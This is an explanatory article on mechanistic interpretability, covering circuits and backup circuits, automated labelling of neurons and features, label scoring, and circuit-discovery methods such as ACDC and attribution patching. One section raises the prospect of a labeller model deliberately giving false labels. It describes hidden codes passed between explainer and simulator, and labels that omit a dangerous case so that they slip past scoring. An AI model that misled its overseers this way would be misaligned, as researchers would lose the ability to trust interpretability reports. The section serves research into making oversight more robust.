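# Finding circuits and backup circuits in neural networks with automated interpretability

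## What are circuits, backup circuits and automated labels?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that reverse engineers the computation inside a trained neural network to explain how it produces its outputs. Much of this research studies circuits. A circuit is a set of components in a network, together with their connections, that causally produces a given behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject. A component is any part of the network that a researcher can study or remove on its own.

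A network can have more than one way of producing the same behaviour. The components that produce it in the undamaged model form the main circuit. When a researcher removes some or all of them (the primary set), other components may have a larger effect than before and maintain the behaviour. These are called backup components, and a group of them is a backup circuit. Researchers call it self-repair when a model loses less of a behaviour after a removal than the removed part had contributed.

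A label is a short description in ordinary language of what a component responds to or does. Researchers used to write labels by hand, but language models now write many of them, mainly because there are so many components. The models that Li and Subramani (2026) studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* each have 234 to 1,188 components when divided coarsely, and 229,376 to 350,208 when divided down to single neurons.

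### The transformer as a running sum

The networks in question are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It then updates the vector at each token position layer by layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and describe it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer contains an attention block followed by an MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, which is a small feed-forward network). After layer *i* the stream is therefore

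r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) is the output of the attention block and m(i) that of the MLP block. The stream does no processing itself. Components take their input from it and add their output back to it, and this is how an early component influences a later one.

An attention block consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel and whose outputs are added together. Each head moves information between positions. It assigns a weight to the current position and each earlier one ("attends" to them), combines the information there according to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and most early circuit research used, has 12 layers of 12 heads. Researchers name a head by its layer and its number within that layer, both counted from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth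 layer.

MLP blocks consist of neurons and process each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron's input weights as a pattern detector. The neuron's activation is a single number that is higher the better the stream matches the pattern. The neuron adds its own fixed vector, scaled by this activation, to the stream.

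Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. Researchers therefore also train a second, smaller network to find features, which are directions in the activations that tend to respond to one kind of input. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A transcoder also uses a few features, but it approximates an MLP block's output from the block's input. Partly because both methods introduce errors, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue for a return to neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. In tests of subject-verb agreement on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly. Researchers still disagree about which unit of analysis is right.

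At the last position, the model multiplies the final stream vector by the unembedding matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum and the multiplication is linear, we can calculate how much each component adds to each logit. If a head adds 2.0 to the logit of "Mary" and 0.5 to that of "John", it adds 1.5 to the logit difference between them, also called the margin. However, a normalisation step rescales the stream before the unembedding, so removing one component also changes the scale applied to all the others.

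### The running example: Mary and John

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and others with the same structure. The right answer here is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

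The circuit finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and add a signal that the name is a repeat. Induction heads add the same signal by another route, using previous-token heads, which record the preceding token at each position. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) collect the signal and pass it to the name-mover heads, which reduces their attention to "John". The name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two negative name movers work against this and lower the margin. Wang and colleagues list 26 heads in seven classes, including eight backups that contribute little until the name movers are removed.

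Researchers wrote the label "name mover" by hand, and two measurements support it. The three heads gave the indirect object an average attention weight of 0.59. When Wang and colleagues simulated full attention to a name, that name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. The account leaves out the MLP blocks. Removing any one of them after the first hurt performance little, but GPT-2 small could no longer do the task when all of them were removed.

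### Ablation and patching

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with something else. Zero is the simplest replacement, but it is arbitrary, and later components may depend on the average output of an earlier one as a fixed offset. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy and chose mean ablation, which inserts the component's average output over a reference set of sentences. Their reference sentences kept the grammar and used three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". A head's average output over such sentences still carries the information that a name comes next, but not which name. Resample ablation inserts the component's output on one other input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the objection from earlier work that this method addresses,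 that zeros and averages both take a network too far from the states that real inputs produce.

The choice of replacement partly determines the task. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) recommends zero ablation for researchers who want the IOI circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all. Mean ablation preserves that behavior outside the circuit, so the circuit only has to pick the right name.

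Activation patching is the general technique of copying a component's output from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions:

- **Noising** starts from a clean run, here the sentence about Mary and John, and overwrites a component with its output from a corrupted run, such as the sentence about Alice, Bob and Charlie. If the margin for "Mary" falls, the component was necessary. This is the same operation as resample ablation.
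- **Denoising** starts from the corrupted run and copies in a component's output from the clean one. If the preference for "Mary" comes back, the component was sufficient to restore it.

Noising and denoising can find different components. Suppose that component C produces the answer only when both A and B supply it with the right input. Noising finds all three, since damage to any of them breaks the behaviour. Denoising finds only C, because restoring A or B alone leaves the other corrupted. Now suppose that C needs only one of the two. Noising A or B alone has no effect, because the other still supplies C, but denoising either one restores the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda give backup heads as a real example of this either-or structure, so the usual method of damaging components one at a time is badly suited to finding them.

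Patching also detects only the components that respond to differences between the two prompts. Swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a sentence about who leads which country reveals the components that process the person, but misses those that make the answer a country.

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most as a measure of success. A component that adds 2 to the answer's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, but it changes the logit difference by about the same amount in both cases. One weakness is that the logit difference also rises when damage to the model merely lowers the wrong answer's logit.

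### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues run a circuit C by itself by ablating everything outside it. F(C) is the circuit's average logit difference, and F(M) is that of the full model M. They judge a circuit by three criteria.

**Faithfulness** is how well the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. For the IOI circuit, the gap was 0.46 and the full model's margin was 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the margin.

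**Completeness** is how closely the circuit matches the model when the same parts are removed from both. For every subset K of the circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small. For example, a model might have two separate routes to the answer, C₁ and C₂, and a margin of 3 with either route alone or with both. A researcher who has found only C₁ has a perfectly faithful circuit, because the circuit and the full model both score 3. But when K is the whole of C₁, the circuit is empty and scores 0, while the model still has C₂ and scores 3, which reveals that the circuit is missing a route.

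**Minimality** means that the circuit has no superfluous parts. For every component v in the circuit, there should be some set K, not containing v, such that removing v on top of K makes a large difference, measured by |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)|. Suppose the circuit now includes both routes, and v is an essential part of C₁. Removing v alone changes nothing, because C₂ keeps the margin at 3. Once C₂ is gone, removing v takes the margin from 3 to 0, so v belongs in the circuit. A component does not belong if this difference is near 0 for every K.

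Completeness is the criterion that matters for backups, and it is the hardest to check because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried removing random subsets and whole classes of heads, and found only small gaps. But when they built up the set of removed heads, K, one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original margin, so the IOI circuit fails the strictest version of the test. They also tried a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so it would look better on faithfulness alone, but random removals were enough to show that it was incomplete.

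Papers use these terms differently. Arora and colleagues measure completeness by removing the whole circuit and nothing else, then report the share of the behaviour that remains, so 0 is a perfect score. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses "completeness" to mean necessity and tests it in much the same way. Both tests check only one K, the entire circuit. They would detect the missing route in the example above, where the whole margin remains after C₁ is removed, but they can miss gaps that appear only when part of a circuit is removed.

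The scores also depend on how the circuit is tested. Wang and colleagues obtained their 87% by mean-ablating whole heads and distinguished between token positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections between components instead, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did. Using resampled activations instead of averages lowered the scores.

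### Why one removal can mislead

The natural way to test whether a component matters is to remove it and see whether the behaviour suffers. If the behaviour suffers only slightly, either the component did little or something else now produces the behaviour, and only further measurements on the damaged model can distinguish the two. The three name movers have the largest direct effect on the right answer in the undamaged model, but when Wang and colleagues removed all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

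Components that work against each other cause a related problem. If one head adds 2 to the margin and another subtracts 2, removing either one changes the result, but removing both leaves it the same. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) makes the general point that a circuit may fail when any single component is removed, yet still work when several are removed together. Removing components one at a time can therefore make every part seem indispensable even when a smaller circuit would work.

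A large drop in accuracy after removing a circuit can also be misleading, because the circuit may not be specific to the task. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, then removed one task's circuit while testing another task. When the circuits were made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, removing another task's circuit lowered accuracy about as much as removing the task's own. The difference averaged 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with a second. The components were important, but most of them were not specific to the task. Circuits made of single neurons were much more task-specific.

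### The stages of the work

A study of a circuit and its backups has five stages:

1. Find the components that affect the behaviour.
2. Label them.
3. Test whether the resulting account is right.
4. Remove the circuit, or a chosen part of it.
5. Look again, by measuring what each remaining component now contributes.

Language models are most useful at the second stage. Usually, one model, the explainer, reads examples of text on which a component is active and writes a label describing what they have in common. A second model, the simulator, then tries to predict the component's activity from the label, and the accuracy of its predictions is the label's score. The label describes the inputs that go with activity, but it doesn't establish how the output would change if the component were missing.

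Language models can also plan experiments. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave circuits that earlier researchers had identified to a system built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. For each component, the system proposed three to five hypotheses, chose experiments, wrote prompts for them and settled on a description. It then grouped components with similar roles. Separate software ran the experiments, including activation patching, and returned the results.

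The first, fourth and fifth stages depend on measurements of the network itself. Patching every component is slow because each patch needs a fresh run of the model, so researchers often use attribution instead, which uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributed and scores all of them at once. The third stage also needs interventions because, as *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) warns, an explanation can look plausible without reflecting what the model computes. Backups are even harder to infer from descriptions, because a component counts as a backup when its effect grows after the primary set is removed. A label written from the undamaged model can at most suggest where to look for that growth.

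## How does a language model label a component, and how good are the labels?

Most automated labelling follows a method that OpenAI published in May 2023. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure, which has four steps for each neuron:

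1. Run the subject model (the model under study) on a large collection of text and record the neuron's activation at every token.
2. Show the explainer the excerpts on which the neuron was most active, together with the activations, and ask for a label.
3. Show the simulator the label and some text without the activations, and ask it to predict the activation at each token.
4. Compare the predictions with the true activations.

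The method rescales activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10 (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*). The simulator gives each number a probability, and its prediction is the average of the numbers weighted by those probabilities. For example, if it splits its probability evenly between 8 and 10, it predicts 9.

### Working out a score

The score is the Pearson correlation between true and predicted activations. Suppose that a neuron's true activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 9 and 1, and that the simulator predicts 0, 1, 8 and 0. The true values have a mean of 2.5 and the predictions have a mean of 2.25. We subtract the means and multiply the results for each token:

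| Token | True | Predicted | True − 2.5 | Predicted − 2.25 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.25 | 5.625 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −2.5 | −1.25 | 3.125 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 6.5 | 5.75 | 37.375 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | −1.5 | −2.25 | 3.375 |

The products add up to 49.5. The squares of the fourth column add up to 57 and those of the fifth to 44.75, so the correlation is

r = 49.5 / √(57 × 44.75) ≈ 0.98

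A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activation, and a score near 0 means the label doesn't help predict it.

Bills and colleagues also designed a stricter test, ablation scoring, which replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measures how far the subject model's output moves:

score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(mean)

D(simulated) is the average change in the model's output probabilities after this replacement, and D(mean) is the change when the neuron's average activation replaces the true values. The score is 1 if the simulated activations leave the output unchanged, and 0 if they change it as much as the average activation does. Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

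The vast majority of labels scored poorly. According to OpenAI's summary, published under the same title, just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (about 0.3%) had a label that scored at least 0.8. Choi and colleagues give the average score as 0.151. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger subject models, and GPT-4's labels were worse than those that people wrote.

Because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, Bills and colleagues also searched for directions in the activations that GPT-4 could explain well. In layer 10, these directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The search adjusted each direction to raise its score, so the result shows that explainable directions exist but not whether the model uses them.

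### Training the explainer and the simulator

Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce kept the procedure but trained their own explainer and simulator. They labelled all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, with separate labels for each neuron's positive and negative activations. To train the explainer, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write 50 labels for each of 2,000 neurons, then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the highest-scoring label for each neuron. They used the new explainer to generate 25 labels per neuron and again kept the best. A small simulator, fine-tuned from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, made it practical to score so many labels.

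Generating several labels for a component helps because their quality varies so much. The excerpts that most strongly activated one neuron in the last layer included a notice to shareholders, a reply in Russian and an Italian sentence about dark matter. The neuron responded to spelling, so labels about subject matter scored poorly. One about technical information and official documentation scored 0.01, and another about stability and reliability scored 0.08. The best label, a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86.

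The whole job cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. A human expert who labelled 100 neurons for comparison spent 3.6 minutes on each. At that rate, labelling every neuron in the model would take about 27,500 hours.

On those 100 neurons, the automated labels averaged 0.61 and the expert's 0.55. The expert could revise each label using the simulator's score but wrote only about three per neuron, compared with the explainer's 25, so some of the difference may come from the number of attempts. When Choi and colleagues switched the simulator to a larger Llama model without fine-tuning, the same labels averaged 0.38 and 0.34. A simulation score therefore depends on the simulator as well as the label. The earlier score of 0.151 came from a different simulator, subject model and text, so 0.61 should not be read as a fourfold improvement.

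### Cheaper tests for millions of features

Sparse autoencoders can have millions of features, too many to score by simulation at these prices. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) therefore turned scoring into yes-or-no questions. A feature is active on less than 0.01% of relevant text, so predicting it mostly means deciding whether it is active at all.

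In detection, a language model reads the label and a set of excerpts, then predicts which excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, the excerpts have some tokens highlighted, and the model judges whether the feature is active on those tokens. A label that names the right word but omits the context the feature also requires can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, especially if the word is common.

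Paulo and colleagues tried two other scores. Surprisal measures how much the label helps a language model predict the text. Embedding uses a small model to turn the label and the text into vectors, then measures how similar the vectors are. To see which scores match human judgement, they asked people to rate 81 labels on a four-point scale across 700 excerpts. Costs are for Llama 3.1 70B, except the embedding cost, which is for the small model.

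| Score | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | not given | 0.34 |
| Embedding | about $50 | 0.32 |

Labels are far cheaper to generate than to test. Paulo and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B label each feature from 40 short examples, at a cost of about $200 per million features. Testing the labels for the same million features with detection would cost about $5,900. Labels from a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not score much higher than Llama's, and both models' labels scored similarly to a human's.

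Labels for features scored much better than labels for neurons, even when Paulo and colleagues counted only the most active neurons at each token. This is a drawback of returning to neurons, which Arora and colleagues favour. But in one large dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 9B, 15% of features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so the explainer had no examples from which to label them. The share fell to 1% when the sample was closer to the autoencoder's training data.

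### What the most active examples leave out

Explainer models are usually given the text on which a component is most active. Those examples are the easiest to describe, but they are a biased sample of what the component does.

A label is most likely to miss a component's weaker activations, and missing them barely lowers the correlation score. In the worked example, a simulator that predicted 0, 0, 9 and 0 would miss the weak activation on the last token and still score 0.99. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the top examples were concise and specific, but less accurate on weaker activations. Sampling examples from the whole range of activations reduced the problem but sometimes produced labels too broad to be useful.

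Choi and colleagues report that neurons with high attribution for a behaviour can have activations outside the top range that their labels describe. This is a serious problem for studying circuits, because a label may accurately describe a neuron's strongest responses but be irrelevant to what the neuron contributes to the behaviour.

Labels can also leave out context. EleutherAI, the research group behind much of the work on detection and fuzzing, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but it will score as well as the correct label if every excerpt in the test contains either "don't stop" or no "stop" at all. Random negative examples rarely expose this problem, because most random text has nothing to do with the feature. When EleutherAI instead took negative examples from text that activates features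 with similar directions, detection accuracy fell from above 80% to about chance. Similar features are often active on the same text, so some of these negative examples may have activated the original feature too, but the drop is large enough to cast doubt on how precise the labels are.

Labels also leave out a component's effects on the output. OpenAI's summary describes a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron could be making a capital letter more likely in the next word or counting sentences, and the same label would fit both. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model output words about reputation. No simple description of its inputs worked, and its label had a detection score of 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for guessing.

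They proposed intervention scoring for such cases. The subject model writes text twice from the same prompt, once normally and once with the feature changed, and a scorer measures how much more likely the label becomes after reading the changed text:

S = average of [log p(label | changed text) − log p(label | normal text)]

Interventions can be compared fairly only if they change the model's output probabilities by the same amount, because a strong enough intervention makes almost any model repeat itself in a way that is easy to describe. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. A poor label may therefore mean that the explainer looked at what activates the component when it should have looked at the component's effect on the output.

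### Writing labels from outputs and connections

Output-based labelling measures how much a feature adds to the logit of each token in the vocabulary. The explainer then receives the tokens with the largest increases, either alone or with the usual examples. The method takes little compute, but it captures only the feature's direct effect on the output, so a feature that works through later components may promote no recognisable set of words.

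Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, use a feature's connections as well. Their two methods apply to transcoders, in which the contribution of an earlier feature *u* to a later feature *f* at a token is roughly

contribution = activation of *u* × (output vector of *u* · input vector of *f*)

The part in brackets depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text.

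The WeightLens method uses this fixed part and needs no explainer. It finds the tokens and earlier features with unusually strong connections to *f*, collects candidate tokens from them, and runs the model to check which candidates activate *f*. The candidates that pass this check become the label. WeightLens found such a label for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. These labels were about as good as those from active examples, or better. Most of the remaining features depend on context, and labels from active examples were poor for them too.

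To account for context, CircuitLens takes each text on which a feature is active, finds which earlier tokens contributed to the activation through attention heads, and hides the rest. It then has the model write 15 more tokens and finds which of them the feature helped to produce. Next, it groups the texts by the earlier components they have in common, which separates texts that activate the feature by different routes. The explainer labels each group and combines the results.

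For example, one feature in layer 21 of Gemma 2 2B is active on "on" and certain verbs, which suggests a label about grammar. Tracing its effect on the output shows that it mainly produces phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". Another feature, in layer 12, is active on seemingly unrelated words from many subjects. Words such as "the", "this", "former" and "latter" activate it through attention, so it responds to things the text has already mentioned or marked as definite.

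CircuitLens labels written from 24 million tokens of text were competitive with ordinary labels written from 2.3 billion, and far fewer of them were too unclear to test. Faithfulness, which here measures whether changing the feature moves the model's output in the direction the label implies, remained low for every method, including the ordinary ones. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suspect that redundancy is the cause, because changing one feature has little effect when others carry the same information. A low score could therefore mean that the label is wrong, or that it is correct but the component has backups.

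Other research uses the connections between features to label whole groups of nodes in an attribution graph.

### Agents that test rival labels

A one-shot label is a guess from a fixed set of examples. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built a system that refines labels through repeated experiments. For each candidate label, an agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, and runs them. It scores the label on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing, then revises it to address the lowest scores. If two quite different labels score about equally well, the system reports both.

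The system can also choose which features to label. It compares groups of prompts, such as Spanish and non-Spanish text, and looks for features that are much more active on one group. This first search deliberately lets through many candidates, and a language model then keeps only 0.2% to 4% of them.

One feature had the one-shot label "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". After the agent tested the feature, all the leading labels included informal French, which was absent from the first label. For another feature, the tests could not distinguish between the labels "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies", so the system flagged the feature as having more than one meaning.

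Marin-Llobet and Ferrando counted how often a refined label ranked above the one-shot label from the same model:

| Model that wrote the labels | Features | Refined label ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 83.3% |

These win rates don't establish that refinement makes labels more accurate. The agent could produce up to four refined labels, which competed with a single one-shot label. With four refined labels, one of them would come first 80% of the time even if all five labels were equally good and the ranking were random. The agent also guided its revisions with the same measures that decided the ranking. The French example does show that refinement can correct a particular mistake. A fairer comparison would give the one-shot method the same number of attempts and test the winners on new prompts.

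*NeuronScope* (2026) describes another system of agents, for neurons with several meanings. One agent proposes broad explanations from the examples that activate the neuron most, a second breaks them into simple parts, and a third groups the parts into separate meanings. A fourth agent then compares each description with the neuron's activations and revises it. The neuron can therefore have several precise labels instead of the single vague one that the standard method gives it.

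### How often are the labels wrong?

A label with a high score can still have many errors. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL in two ways. The first test treated each label as a claim that the neuron is active on all inputs about a concept and on no others, so it counted an error whenever the neuron was inactive on an input that fit the label or active on one that didn't. The second test checked whether the neuron carries the concept, in which case changing its activation should change how the model handles the concept. Even the labels GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates on the first test, and the second found little or no evidence that their neurons had the causal effect the labels implied.

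Those labels date from 2023, and both explainers and components have improved since, but the criticism of the method still largely applies. Detection, fuzzing and simulation all measure whether a label predicts activity, and a label that predicts activity better isn't necessarily a better causal explanation. Atkinson and Feucht add that many high-scoring labels are extremely vague, which makes it hard to decide what would count as an error. Huang, Geiger and colleagues raised the possibility of replacing ordinary language with something more exact, such as a programming language.

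Human raters can check only small samples of labels. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) budgeted about $2.20 for each neuron-label pair, with three paid raters per input and 180 inputs per neuron. The expected error in the estimated correlation was still about 20% to 25%, depending on the method used to combine the ratings. At that price, checking one label for each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would cost about $1 million, nearly 50 times what Choi and colleagues spent on writing and scoring the labels.

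### Could a labeller give false labels on purpose?

The errors described so far are unintentional. Golimblevskaia and colleagues also warn that explaining one opaque model with another may only shift the opacity to the explaining model. They cite *Deceptive Automated Interpretability* (Lermen, Dziemian and Pérez-Campanero Antolín, 2025), which studies language models that coordinate to fool oversight systems.

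Scoring offers limited protection against misleading labels. If the explainer and the simulator are similar models, a label might contain a hint that helps the simulator but means something else to a human reader. Bills and colleagues checked for such hidden codes by asking people to compare labels, and found that people preferred the ones with higher scores. This result was reassuring about GPT-4 in 2023, but the check did not test a model that was trying to deceive. Choi and colleagues point out that a fine-tuned simulator can develop a similar problem by accident, because training may reward patterns in labels that make no sense to people.

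Omissions from a label are harder to catch. If a feature responds to a thousand harmless excerpts and one dangerous instruction, a label that leaves out the instruction will score almost as well as a complete one on any test that uses ordinary text. An independent scorer would not help unless someone also chose test prompts to look for the missing case.

### Putting activations into words directly

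All of these methods infer a label from examples or connections, but a model can also read the activation itself. Paulo and colleagues describe a version in which the subject model labels its own features. A researcher asks the model for the meaning of a placeholder token, inserts the feature's vector into the residual stream at that token's position, and uses the model's answer as the label. Because the prompt is short and contains no examples, this method may take much less compute than the standard one.

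Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, released in 2026, include a model called the activation verbaliser, which is trained to describe the whole activation vector at a layer. This method doesn't require choosing top examples. But the verbaliser was trained on whole activation vectors, which combine many features at once. A single feature's vector falls outside that training, so the verbaliser's label for it needs the same tests as any other label.

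## How are circuits found automatically, and how are they tested?

Researchers found the first circuits by choosing patching experiments by hand, which was slow even for small models. Automated methods represent the model as a graph and prune connections until only those needed for the behaviour remain.

### The model as a graph

The nodes of the graph are the model's components, usually attention heads and MLP blocks, plus the input tokens and the output logits. An edge runs from each node to every later node that receives its output. Because the residual stream is a sum, every component receives the output of all the earlier layers, so there are far more edges than nodes. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, which has 158 nodes. The count treats each head's query, key and value inputs separately. The query and key determine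 where the head attends, and the value determines what it copies.

To test a candidate circuit, a researcher runs the model on the clean prompt but replaces what the edges outside the circuit carry. The input to a component *v* is then

input(v) = sum over all earlier components u of [ i × z(u) + (1 − i) × z′(u) ]

where i is 1 if the edge from *u* to *v* is in the circuit and 0 if it isn't, z(u) is the output of *u* in the current run, and z′(u) is its output on the corrupted prompt. If every edge is in the circuit, this is the full model on the clean prompt. If none is, it is the full model on the corrupted one. Removing edges is more precise than removing components, because a head can lose its influence on one later head and keep its influence on another.

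With 32,491 edges there are 2^32,491 possible circuits. No method can try them all, and the methods differ mainly in how they avoid it.

### ACDC: testing one edge at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Conmy and colleagues, introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) in 2023. The researcher still chooses the behaviour, the prompts and the size of the components. ACDC then prunes the graph as follows:

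1. Start with the full graph and a threshold τ.
2. Go through the nodes from the output back to the input.
3. At each node, take one incoming edge and replace what it carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
4. Measure how far the output probabilities now are from those of the full model. The measure is the KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they move apart.
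5. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.
6. Repeat until every edge has had its test.

Suppose τ is 0.05 and the partly pruned graph has a divergence of 0.20. An edge is pruned if removing it raises the divergence to 0.22, but kept if removing it raises the divergence to 0.30. Each edge is tested in a model without the edges already pruned, so the order of the tests can change the result, as Conmy and colleagues saw in one of their experiments.

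Every test needs a new run of the model. On the IOI task, a search that did not separate queries, keys and values took 8 minutes on one NVIDIA A100 GPU. Searches that kept more than 10% of the edges sometimes took several hours. The number of runs grows with the number of edges, or roughly with the square of the number of components, so searching large models takes a lot of compute.

The researchers checked ACDC against circuits already found by hand. One was for the "greater-than" task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which were in the manual circuit, and found all five types of component. However, it missed most of the 262 edges in the researchers' version of the manual circuit.

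On the IOI task, ACDC kept nine heads, all of them among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified by hand. It missed the negative name movers. With a lower threshold, ACDC found a circuit of 443 edges that included them, but this circuit also included many heads that were not among the 26.

To compare methods without depending on one threshold, Conmy and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a method separates the edges in the manual circuit from the rest. A perfect method would score 1, and guessing would score 0.5. ACDC scored 0.87 on the IOI task, 0.85 on greater-than, and 0.98 on the docstring task, in which a four-layer model predicts the next parameter name in the documentation of a Python function. The scores are calculated as if the manual circuits were correct, so a method loses points for finding a real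 edge that the people who found those circuits missed.

The results also depend on the metric used in the search. When ACDC used the logit difference instead of the KL divergence, its AUC on the IOI task fell to 0.59. Searching for a high logit difference can remove the heads that lower it. Some of the IOI circuits found this way scored higher than the model they were supposed to explain, with logit differences above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model.

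### Attribution patching: estimating every edge at once

Attribution patching replaces the thousands of separate runs with an estimate from gradients. Let M(a) be the metric, for example the margin, when an edge carries the activation a and everything else is as in the clean run. Patching the edge with its corrupted value a′ changes the metric by M(a′) − M(a). Close to a, the metric behaves like a straight line whose slope is the gradient, so

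M(a′) ≈ M(a) + (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

and therefore

effect of patching ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge in the graph. The forward passes, one on each prompt, give a and a′ for every edge. The backward pass, the calculation that training uses to obtain gradients, gives all the gradients. For an edge from *u* to *v*, the formula uses the gradient at the input of *v*, because the edge's value is added to that input.

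A toy model with two edges shows how the estimate works and how it fails. Suppose the edges carry the numbers a and b, and the margin is

M = a + 3 × min(b, 1)

The second term stops growing once b reaches 1. On the clean prompt a and b are both 2, so the margin is 5.

| Edge | Clean value | Corrupted value | Gradient at the clean value | Estimated effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
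| a | 2 | 1 | 1 | (1 − 2) × 1 = −1 | 4 − 5 = −1 |
| b | 2 | 0 | 0 | (0 − 2) × 0 = 0 | 2 − 5 = −3 |

The estimate for a is exact because the margin is linear in a. The estimate for b is badly wrong. Small changes around b = 2 don't change the margin, so the gradient is 0, but patching b with its corrupted value lowers the margin three times as much as patching a does.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to edges and called this edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP averages each edge's score over many pairs of prompts and keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores. In the toy model, EAP would keep a and discard b if the circuit were limited to one edge.

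Even so, EAP recovered the manual circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. It did this despite inaccurate estimates. On the docstring task, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's estimates were only weakly related to the true effects of patching (R² = 0.27) and overestimated them by a factor of about two. They recommend using EAP to discard most of the graph and then ACDC to test the remaining edges. On the docstring task, this worked better than EAP alone.

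### Averaging the gradient along the way

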